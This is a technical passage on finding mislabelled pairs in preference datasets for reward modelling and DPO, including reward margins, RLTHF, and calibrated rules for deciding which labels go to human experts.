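Repeating the whole training run takes more compute but shows which labels are consistently contradicted by models trained the same way. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten used the same pairs in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the reward for the response labelled better minus the reward for the other, averaged over the ten models. This average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average preferred the response labelled worse, even though they had trained on that label.

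The researchers checked whether these labels were wrong by having GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. This is evidence that the labels were wrong, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4 is not an expert and may share some preferences with the reward models.

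Disagreement among the ten models was much less informative. The standard deviation of the margins was highest for both the most clearly right and the most clearly wrong labels. One pair that the researchers give as an example of an incorrect label had a mean margin of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A pair with a clearly correct label, in which the better response refuses to reveal a singer's home address, had a mean of 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99. Ranking by standard deviation would send the correct label to an expert first, and mutual information would be close to zero for both. Of these measures, only the sign of the mean shows that the first label conflicts with the models' predictions.

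The researchers also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. Flipping the labels in the weakest two tenths made their models much better. This improvement adds less than it seems to, because a reward model trained on reversed labels should learn roughly the reverse ranking, which is better than chance when the original ranking is worse than chance.

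In a more useful test on the full dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the doubtful pairs but flipped their labels, or softened them so that training no longer pushed the model towards complete certainty. The resulting reward models performed steadily on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where the two matched. The ordinary reward model scored higher on the original labels but fluctuated on the other two sets, which suggests that it had fitted errors common to the training and validation data. Language models trained against the corrected reward models handled harmful prompts clearly better, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests, again as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

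A developer who checked only the original validation labels would have chosen the worse reward model. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same problem with image classifiers. When 40% of the evaluation labels were wrong, one classifier scored 46.5% and another 45.9%, but their true accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%. They recommend relabelling the evaluation data until its labels are acceptable, and only then relabelling the training data.

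### Separating wrong labels from hard ones

Their score for choosing which labels to check, cross-entropy minus entropy, is meant to put clear errors ahead of difficult items. For a pair with one recorded label, to which the model gives probability p, it simplifies to

score = (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/p]

Below p = 0.5, where the model opposes the label, the score falls steadily as p rises. Subtracting the entropy therefore leaves these pairs in the same order as ranking them by p alone. This helps explain why Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term mattered less for chest X-rays, which had two possible labels, than for photographs, which had ten, and why they left it out of their main X-ray simulation.

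When p is above 0.5, the score can rank labels in an unhelpful order. A label with a probability of 0.99 scores −0.05 and one with 0.60 scores −0.16, so the expert would review the nearly certain label first. For preference pairs, which also have only two possible labels, ranking by p is simpler and safer.

In simulations, raising the share of correct labels to 90% took 2.5 times as many new labels for photographs, and 3 times as many for X-rays, when examples were chosen at random instead of by a standard classifier's ranking. But 85% of the photograph labels and about 87% of the X-ray labels were correct at the start, so reaching 90% meant fixing only about a third of the wrong photograph labels and a fifth of the wrong X-ray labels. The most obvious errors come first in the ranking, so its advantage would probably shrink in a more thorough clean-up.

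The same study tested whether committee disagreement finds wrong labels. BALD, the mutual-information method, nearly matched the score on classifier accuracy but improved the labels themselves much less, because it favoured items near the boundary between classes over clear errors. Ranking by conflict with the recorded label is therefore better for a developer who wants a correct dataset and not only a slightly better model. A more recent project, *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, does this with a committee. It selects the 24,997 video frames whose recorded labels fit the committee's predictions worst for manual correction.

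### Scoring pairs that the model has not trained on

The usual remedy for memorisation is cross-validation, in which each model scores only the data left out of its training. If the 10,000 pairs in the running example were split into five parts, each of five models would train on 8,000 pairs and score the other 2,000.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) developed the technique of the same name into a general method, which starts from such held-out predictions. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives to that class over the items labelled with it, and uses the average as a threshold. If the threshold for "response A is better" is 0.80, a pair labelled B counts as a probable error when the model gives A at least 0.80, but not when it gives A 0.65. Because each class has its own threshold, the method adjusts for a model that is overconfident about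 one class and underconfident about another. Counting the probable errors also gives an estimate of how many labels of each class are wrong.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class. This is reasonable for photographs, where people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. In preference data, though, the only classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", and the order is usually arbitrary, so knowing the true class is almost no help in predicting which pairs people get wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that errors in preference data depend on the particular prompt and response.

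Pan and colleagues nevertheless used Cleanlab, the open-source software for confident learning, to estimate the error rates of five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the items in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures are hard to believe as error rates, because Pan and colleagues scored responses one at a time, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. A good response that lost to a better one can therefore look mislabelled. They also report no human check of the flagged items. Such checks matter because in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors that confident learning flagged in a set of photographs did not match the ones people recognised.

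The main drawback of cross-validation is the extra training. With k parts, each model trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, so training all k models takes k − 1 times as much compute as an ordinary run, or four times as much for five parts. Splitting the data in half takes no more compute than one ordinary run, but each model then learns from only half the labels and will be less sure of many correct ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split preference data in half at random three times and trained six models, using about as much compute as three full runs. This gave them three held-out predictions to average for every pair.

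Related pairs also need to stay in the same part of the data. Many comparisons in the Reddit data that Melo and colleagues used, for example, shared a prompt. If comparisons of the same summaries end up in different parts, a model can memorise an error in one part and repeat it in another. Even a careful split can't remove a mistake that the labeller makes throughout the data, because every model will learn it from the other parts.

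### Hard, rare and minority labels

Held-out scoring also doesn't show why the model gives a label a low probability. Gao and colleagues measured how long models took to learn each pair outside the training data. They recorded the step after which the model's implicit reward, a score computed from the language model itself, consistently and clearly favoured the labelled response. The order in which models learned the pairs was very similar across runs and training samples. Because this measure requires evaluating the model after every update, they tested held-out loss as a substitute that needs less computation. It ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

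Leaving out the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%. This gain does not show that those pairs were mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of another dataset did not improve results, though this test can't rule out a smaller group of errors, because the dataset was of high quality and flipping so many labels would have made many correct ones wrong. Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence. A 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Larger models benefited from pairs that harmed smaller ones, which is hard to explain if most of those pairs had wrong labels.

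Unusual items can also be mistaken for labelling errors. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in a set of photographs, the images the model forgot most often were mislabelled. But in the original data, the most forgotten images included correctly labelled ones with uncommon features. A correct label on a rare kind of legal question could follow the same path as the memorised error in the table, from 0.20 to 0.98, because the model has few similar pairs to learn from.

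In preference data, an unusual label may reflect a minority opinion. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked reward margins while a language model trained directly on data with conflicting preferences. Margins rose for the majority's preferences, but those for the minority's stayed negative and kept falling, as they would for a wrong label. Flipping every label with a negative margin would therefore replace minority opinions with the majority's. Sending these pairs to an expert is safer, as long as the expert can keep a reasonable minority label.

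## Reward margins and the implicit reward of a trained model

After preference training, a language model can score responses itself, so a developer can calculate reward margins without a separate reward model. The calculation needs only the trained model and its reference copy, not a committee of models or a series of saved checkpoints. The sign of a margin shows whether the model's scores agree with the recorded label. The size is harder to interpret, and most studies that rank pairs by margin do so to choose training data, not to find wrong labels.

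### Where the implicit reward comes from

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, normally the same language model before preference training. For a prompt x and a response y, training should make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

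r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. As Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, this problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

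The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, raises them for responses with a high reward, and divides by Z(x), the total that makes them add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Nobody can calculate the second in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the second term depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a preference pair share, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other to get the margin. Because the implicit reward leaves out this term, we can compare implicit rewards only between responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model to make the recorded labels probable.

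Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is 4 for the response labelled better and 1 for the other. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.57, which makes the pair contested. If the log-ratio were instead 30 higher for the response labelled worse, the margin would be −3 and the probability 0.05, so the model would conflict with the recorded label. A 10% rise in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) is enough to produce a lead of 30 over a 300-token response, even though that lead corresponds to a factor of about ten trillion (e^30).

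With β at 0.5, the same lead would give a margin of −15. A threshold such as −3 is therefore meaningful only for the β used in training, but changing β does not change the order of the pairs.

The margin also measures how much training changed the model's preference between two responses. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) rewrites it as the trained model's log-odds between the two responses minus the reference model's. If both models assign one response a thousand times the probability of the other, the margin is zero.

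Both models must read both responses, so each pair takes four passes. The scoring model needn't be the one the developer plans to train. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, scored pairs with public models from three families and used each family's margins to choose training data. The resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench, a public test. Qi and colleagues suggest that different models rank pairs by difficulty in a similar order, though similar RewardBench scores are only indirect evidence for that.

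### Near zero, strongly positive and strongly negative

A margin near zero means that preference training has barely separated the two responses. The pair may be ambiguous, or the model may have been trained on too few similar pairs. A strongly positive margin means that the implicit reward is much higher for the response labeled as preferred, so a routing rule would normally not send the pair for review. A strongly negative margin means that the implicit reward is much higher for the other response, which is the best reason to have an expert check the label.

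A label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05 can have much less than a 95% chance of being wrong. If the model's probabilities are accurate, careful labellers comparing 1,000 pairs in which one response leads by a margin of 3 would still choose the trailing response about 47 times. If one label in ten is then reversed at random, about 43 of those choices remain, and about 95 labels that agreed with the model now oppose it. About 69% of the labels that oppose the model at this margin are therefore wrong.

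| Log-ratio lead of the response labelled better | Reward margin (β = 0.1) | Probability of the recorded label | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 8% |
| −3 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 13% |
| −30 | −3 | 0.05 | 69% |

On these assumptions, contested pairs are wrong about as often as the average pair, so an expert looking for errors should start with the strongly negative margins. Contested pairs are worth reviewing for a different reason, which is that only a new judgement can settle them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that even if the true margin is known, and reversed and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test for whether a single label is reversed errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|margin|). That is 43% at a margin of 0.3 and 5% at a margin of 3.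 Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires margins on the order of log n, or about 9 for the 10,000 pairs in the running example.

The last column of the table also assumes that the errors are random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows how errors in the training labels shift the margins themselves. For any pair, the best-fitting margin is the log-odds of the label the training data would give it. If careful labellers would choose response A 90% of the time, the margin should be 2.2. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random cuts the share of labels favouring A to 74% and the margin to 1.0, but the model still prefers A. If an AI judge reverses 70% of the labels on pairs of this kind, the share falls to 34% and the margin to −0.7. The model then prefers the wrong response and gives wrong labels positive margins.

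Negative margins can also be too common for experts to review them all. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. At that rate, the running example would have 2,000 to 3,000 such pairs, but its budget covers only 1,000 reviews.

Two recent methods act on the three readings without any expert. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) turns each pair's margin into weights for three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a large margin, in proportion to the weights. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the resulting models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. Luo and colleagues instead give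 each pair a reliability weight from 1 (trusted) through 0.5 (ignored) to 0 (reversed). When they deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, their model's win rate did not fall as the share rose.

Margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold flags more and more pairs. Both teams adjust for this. Cho and colleagues subtract a running average from each margin and divide by a running standard deviation. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a margin of 0.5 becomes −1.5, and a label that the model mildly supports starts to look reversed. Luo and colleagues divide by a measure of spread but don't subtract the average, which is safer for routing because a negative value always means disagreement. Neither method can distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model has misjudged, so either may reverse a correct label if no expert is involved.

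### Small margins as training data

Studies that select pairs with small margins look at first like work on checking labels, but the best-known ones are about training.

In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested ways of choosing which new preference pairs to label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 pairs, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. Throughout the study, an existing reward model, PairRM, labelled pairs in place of human experts. Labelling the pairs with the smallest margins produced better models than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the largest margins produced worse ones. Melikidze and colleagues later found large predicted gaps more useful, but their responses came from 30 different models instead of one.

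The same experiment shows that a large margin can be weak evidence. The model's preferred response matched PairRM's choice on 54% to 55% of the pairs selected for small margins, and on only 61% to 63% of those selected for large ones. If one recorded label in ten were wrong at random, a label that disagreed with this model on a large-margin pair would still be right about 85% of the time. The table's figure of 69% wrong holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and a lightly trained model's may not be.

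Qi and colleagues selected from pairs that already had labels. They kept the 10% with the lowest margins, so a margin of −3 came before one of 0, and trained on those pairs without changing the labels. In their mathematical argument for the method, they set negative margins aside as undesirable, but their selection rule takes those pairs first. They therefore trained on the pairs that a checking rule would send to an expert.

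The method still worked fairly well. On Skywork, which has 77,000 pairs, a reward model trained on the selected tenth scored 75.9% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for the full set. On SHP, which has 385,000 pairs, training on the selected tenth gave 70.6% and training on the full set gave 70.1%. These results suggest that many low-margin labels in those datasets were useful, but nobody checked whether the labels were right.

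Other results suggest the opposite. Gao and colleagues improved a model by leaving out the hardest half of UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that Qi and colleagues also used. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed DPO so that pairs with strongly negative margins had less influence. The length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model rose from 48.2% to 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Giving those pairs more influence produced worse results than ordinary DPO. The paper also cites evidence that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly, even though it gives them the most weight. A negative margin can therefore persist after training on a correct label, so it is a reason to review the pair but does not show that the label is wrong.

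### RLTHF step by step

The best-developed method for checking labels by margin is Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combine AI labels with a limited number of human ones. The margins come from a separate reward model, not from an implicit reward, though the curated pairs can go on to DPO training. The procedure runs as follows:

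1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair using a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these AI labels.
3. The reward model scores the pairs it has just trained on, and the software sorts them from the highest margin to the lowest.
4. The sorted margins form a curve with two sharp bends. Above the upper bend, the elbow, the AI labels are mostly right. Below the lower bend, the knee, they are much less reliable.
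5. The software finds the reflection point, where the margin equals the elbow's with the sign reversed. If the elbow is at 3, the reflection point is at −3. It flips every label below this point automatically.
6. People label a batch of pairs, starting from the reflection point.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs and on the AI-labelled pairs with high margins, and the cycle repeats.

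Two settings control the new training set in the last step. Amplification repeats each human-labelled pair, four times by default, so that a few thousand human labels aren't swamped by the AI ones. Back-off excludes AI-labelled pairs for some distance above the knee. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds, because the first labels contain the most errors.

Automatic flips save the most human effort, but they risk making correct labels wrong without any expert seeing them. Suppose 300 pairs in the running example fall below the reflection point and 70% of their labels are wrong. Flipping them all corrects 210 labels and spoils 90. This is a net gain, but it would be a net loss if fewer than half of the labels were wrong, which could easily happen with a poorly calibrated reward model or many minority opinions.

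Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, the set of Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues also used. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, but the procedure ran on a random quarter of each, so people labelled about 24% and 28% of the pairs it cleaned. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

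For comparison, the researchers added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs and kept the AI labels for the rest. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that the random labels raised accuracy by only about one or two percentage points.

It would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to the choice of pairs. A separate experiment, with the weaker GPT-4o mini supplying the first labels, removed parts of the method:

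| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF accuracy | TL;DR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without amplification and back-off, human labels on the selected pairs added almost nothing. Xu and colleagues describe the random comparison as simply mixing human labels into the AI ones. A fairer test would give randomly chosen labels the same amplification and back-off. Without that test, we don't know how much of the gain comes from finding the right pairs and how much from training on cleaner data with extra weight on the human labels.

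### What stood in for the human labels

No annotators took part in these experiments. Where the procedure called for a human label, the researchers used one from the public dataset, but they had already flipped many of those labels. According to the appendix, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels, flipped every label that contradicted the model's predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth in all their experiments.

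They flipped the labels because both datasets contain many mistakes, and mistaken human labels would concentrate among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects. Language models trained by DPO on the flipped labels beat a baseline model in 55.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 51.0% for the original labels. On TL;DR the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, so these results are evidence that the flips helped on balance, but not that each flip was correct.

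The simulated expert labels are harder to accept as a basis for the headline result. They were chosen to be consistent under one reward model, so they should be unusually easy for another to learn. They were also made by flipping labels with negative margins, and RLTHF uses the same sign to look for errors. Real experts would sometimes contradict both models or find a pair too close to call, which the simulated experts never did. RLTHF is said to beat full human labelling, with win rates of 58.1% against 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% against 60.2% on TL;DR, but the "human" labels in that comparison were the flipped ones. The result supports RLTHF as a way to recover a consistent set of preferences from noisy AI labels, but it is much weaker evidence of what 6% of a real expert's effort would achieve.

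Before relying on the high-margin labels, Xu and colleagues ask for human feedback on a few of them, less than 0.1% of the data. If people often disagree with these AI labels, the developer should rewrite the instructions to the AI labeller. This check can show that the labeller has badly misunderstood the task, but the sample is far too small to measure a modest error rate. In the running example, it would contain fewer than 10 pairs. If 6.1% of the labels in that region were wrong, a sample of 10 would contain no errors more than half the time.

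### Ties, data quality and length

The three readings assume that evenly matched pairs have margins near zero, but this is often untrue of models trained by ordinary DPO. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a model write 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers trained one model by DPO on clear pairs only, as developers usually do, and measured its margins on new pairs.

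With β at 0.1, the margins of the tied pairs averaged only 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2. The model gave most tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. A routing rule would keep some of these labels as certainly right and send others to an expert as certainly wrong. RLTHF's automatic flips would reverse a tie, which does little harm to that label but makes the number of apparent errors meaningless.

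Including tied pairs in ordinary DPO training cut the standard deviation to 4.8 but made the translations worse. Chen and colleagues got better results by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with extensions that allow ties. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, a response wins with probability sigmoid(d − α), where d is its reward margin and α is the smallest difference that a judge can reliably notice. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, or about 1.1, so two equal responses each win 25% of the time and tie 50% of the time. Training then pushes the margins of tied pairs towards zero.

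This version had a standard deviation of 1.3 on tied pairs, and its translations were about as good as those of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. It correctly classified 71.7% of the tied pairs, up from 33.1%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%. Training it requires data that mark ties, which many datasets lack because their developers forced a choice or discarded close pairs. The results also come from translations whose quality was measured automatically, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the method helps experts find wrong labels.

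A second objection is that margins may not track data quality even when a pair has a clear winner. An earlier method, β-DPO, treats a large margin as a sign of a large difference in quality and adjusts β for each batch accordingly. Lee and colleagues examined individual pairs and found that the margin did not always reflect their quality. Their evidence is a set of selected examples, so it can't show how common the problem is.

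Lee and colleagues address this by adjusting β separately for each pair. They estimate how the model's preference between the two responses would change if β were slightly higher or lower, then move β in the direction that separates the responses better. The estimate reuses outputs from the trained and reference models, so it needs no extra passes. A Llama 3 model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. However, the method was designed to train a better model, which may not flag questionable labels more reliably.

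The third problem is that the margin depends on response length, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the log-probability of the response labelled worse has risen by 0.1 per token and that of the other response has not changed. With β at 0.1, the margin is −0.3 if the response labelled worse has 30 tokens and −3 if it has 300. The short pair then looks contested and the long pair looks mislabelled, even though the change per token is the same.

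Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it did not help in the two studies that tried it. Yang and colleagues found that normalising considerably changed how pairs ranked across the dataset. When they picked the smallest-margin pair for each prompt, models trained on the normalised selection did slightly worse, winning 47.8% of comparisons. When they ranked all the pairs together, the models did about equally well. Qi and colleagues found that normalising lowered the RewardBench score from 75.9% to 74.2%. Selecting the longest pairs without looking at margins gave 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs, so length alone explains some of the benefit of their method but not most of it.

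Both studies measured how useful the selected pairs were for training, where longer responses may help simply because they contain more text to learn from. That advantage is irrelevant to checking labels, so normalised margins could still be better at finding errors. A developer could also rank each pair only against others of similar length, which would keep long responses from filling the expert's queue, though neither study tested this.

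## Deciding which items go to an expert

A score ranks pairs by how doubtful their labels look, but the developer still has to decide how far down the list experts should go. That stopping point determines both the cost of review and the quality of the labels that nobody checks, so the developer can't choose the two independently.

### Budgets and thresholds

With a fixed budget, the developer sorts the pairs by score and sends the top k to experts (the top 1,000 in the running example). The cost is certain, but the quality of the remaining labels depends on the ranking. Chiaburu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Expert-AI Collaboration for Efficient Soil Horizon Annotation*, tested several rankings on a model that marks the depth of each layer in a photograph of a soil pit and names the layer. They sorted the model's predictions by uncertainty and replaced the top k with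 the correct answers, as a perfect expert would.

Ranking the depth predictions by the spread of the model's answers over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off, did no better than random choice at any budget. Ranking them by the width of their conformal intervals, which are built to contain the true depth 90% of the time, did better. A second model, trained on held-out data to predict the size of the first model's errors, determined each interval's width. A developer who already has some expert labels may therefore do better by using them to learn where errors occur than by relying on spread alone.

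With a fixed threshold, experts review every pair whose recorded label has a probability below, say, 90%. The number of reviews then depends on the data. If the probabilities are calibrated, at least 90% of the labels that skip review will be right, but AI judges tend to be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts and kept only the verdicts in which it was at least 90% confident. The kept verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

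The threshold can also be set from each batch's scores. *AERO* splits each batch at the point that most clearly separates low scores from high ones. This lets the threshold adapt as scores drift during training, but it splits every batch, even one whose labels are all correct.

| Rule | What the developer fixes | What varies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The number of reviews | Errors among unreviewed labels | Higher scores mean more errors |
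| Fixed threshold | The score that triggers a review | Reviews and errors | Scores are calibrated probabilities |
| Batch threshold | Nothing | Reviews and errors | The low group in each batch is safe to leave |
| Calibrated threshold | The agreement rate of unreviewed labels | The number of reviews | A labelled sample resembles the rest of the data |

### A threshold that guarantees agreement

Only the calibrated threshold gives a guarantee about the labels that experts don't review. In Jung and colleagues' version, the developer chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. People then label a calibration set, which had 500 items in the main experiments.

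For each threshold, the developer counts the calibration items on which the judge's confidence meets the threshold (n) and how many of those the judge and people disagree on (k). The observed disagreement rate, k/n, could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound. This bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ. The search starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step as long as the bound stays at or below α.

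Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and 200 calibration items pass a threshold. The method accepts the threshold only if the judge disagrees with people on 14 of them or fewer. A rule that required only an observed rate below 10% would accept 19. The stricter limit makes a large difference to how often the method reaches its target:

| Method | Summaries: share judged | Summaries: runs reaching 90% agreement | Chat: share judged | Chat: runs reaching 85% agreement |
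|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fixed threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, guaranteed threshold | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, the cheapest of the three judges. If its confidence is below its calibrated threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 is also below its own threshold. A pair that none of them can judge confidently gets no verdict, so in a labelling project it would go to an expert. If the judges left the same share of the 10,000 pairs in the running example without a verdict as they did of the summaries, about 4,430 pairs would need an expert, at a cost of roughly $18,000 to $142,000. These judges are old, and better ones should leave fewer pairs for experts, but a developer who can afford only 1,000 reviews may still find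 that no threshold satisfies both the budget and the guarantee.

A good measure of confidence reduces the number of pairs left over. Jung and colleagues prompt each judge five times, each time with example judgements from a different annotator, and average the probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points. The gap still fell to 11.3 points when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging rather than from imitating particular annotators.

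The same procedure can check labels that already exist. The recorded label replaces the judge's verdict, and the model's probability for that label replaces the judge's confidence. The proof requires only a score for each item and a record of whether the label matched the human one, as long as the calibration labels were not used to train the scoring model.

The guarantee depends on the calibration items being a random sample of the pairs the rule will later handle. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and evaluating on responses from others. The method still reached its target in more than 90% of runs. Preference training may change a language model's responses more than responses differ between chatbots, so a developer who collects pairs during training should recalibrate periodically.

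The guarantee also covers only agreement with whoever labelled the calibration set, and their labels may be wrong. A threshold calibrated on crowd labels would probably keep many labels that experts would reject. Finally, the guaranteed rate is an average, so agreement could be 90% overall but 50% on legal questions if those are a small part of the data.

### When a review is worth its cost

None of these rules asks whether a particular review is worth paying for. To work that out, let q be the chance that the recorded label is wrong, e the chance that the expert's label would be wrong, V the value of having a correct label instead of a wrong one, and c the cost of the review. Keeping the recorded label is worth V(1 − q) on average. Replacing it with the expert's label is worth V(1 − e) − c. Review is the better choice when

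(q − e) × V > c

Suppose a correct label is worth $20, a review costs $5, and the expert is wrong 10% of the time. A label with a 40% chance of being wrong should go to the expert, because the expected gain is (0.4 − 0.1) × $20 = $6, which is more than the review costs. A label with a 30% chance of being wrong should not, because the gain is only $4. The break-even point is the expert's error rate plus the review cost divided by the value of a correct label, or 10% + $5/$20 = 35%. If the expert is as likely to be wrong as the recorded label, the expected gain is zero and the item should not go to that expert, however doubtful its label looks.

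In the earlier table of reward margins, only the labels that the model strongly opposed would pass this test, because they had a 69% chance of being wrong. The contested labels had an 8% to 13% chance. The break-even point is lower for labels that matter more. For example, it falls to 12.5% if a correct label about drug doses is worth $200.

Few developers can say how much a correct label is worth in money, but they can set a budget for expert review instead. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved how best to divide items between a model and human experts when the experts' share is limited. The best rule sends an item to an expert if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold, which is the same for every item. The threshold is set at the point where the budget runs out, but never below zero, so items on which the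 expert is expected to do worse stay with the model even if money is left over.

For checking labels, this means ranking pairs by (q − e) × V and reviewing the top 1,000. The expected gain on the last pair reviewed shows whether the budget is sensible. If that gain is $9 and a review costs $5, more reviews would be worth buying. If it is $2, the developer is already buying too many.

When experts are equally reliable on every pair and every label has the same value, ranking by q alone gives the same order as ranking by expected gain. Otherwise, it can put pairs that gain little from review ahead of pairs that gain much more. Suppose one pair is ambiguous, so the recorded label has a 50% chance of being wrong and the expert's label would have a 45% chance. Another pair's label has a 40% chance of being wrong, but an expert would err only 5% of the time. If a correct label is worth $20, reviewing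 the first pair gains $1 on average and reviewing the second gains $7, yet ranking by q puts the first pair higher.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a model to decide when an expert should take over. Older work on rejection, which began with the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the model a fixed penalty for each item it declines to answer, so it should answer whenever it is confident enough. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the penalty depend on the expert's mistakes. They proved that when only accuracy counts, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the cost rule when reviews cost nothing, and their method can also include a cost for each query.

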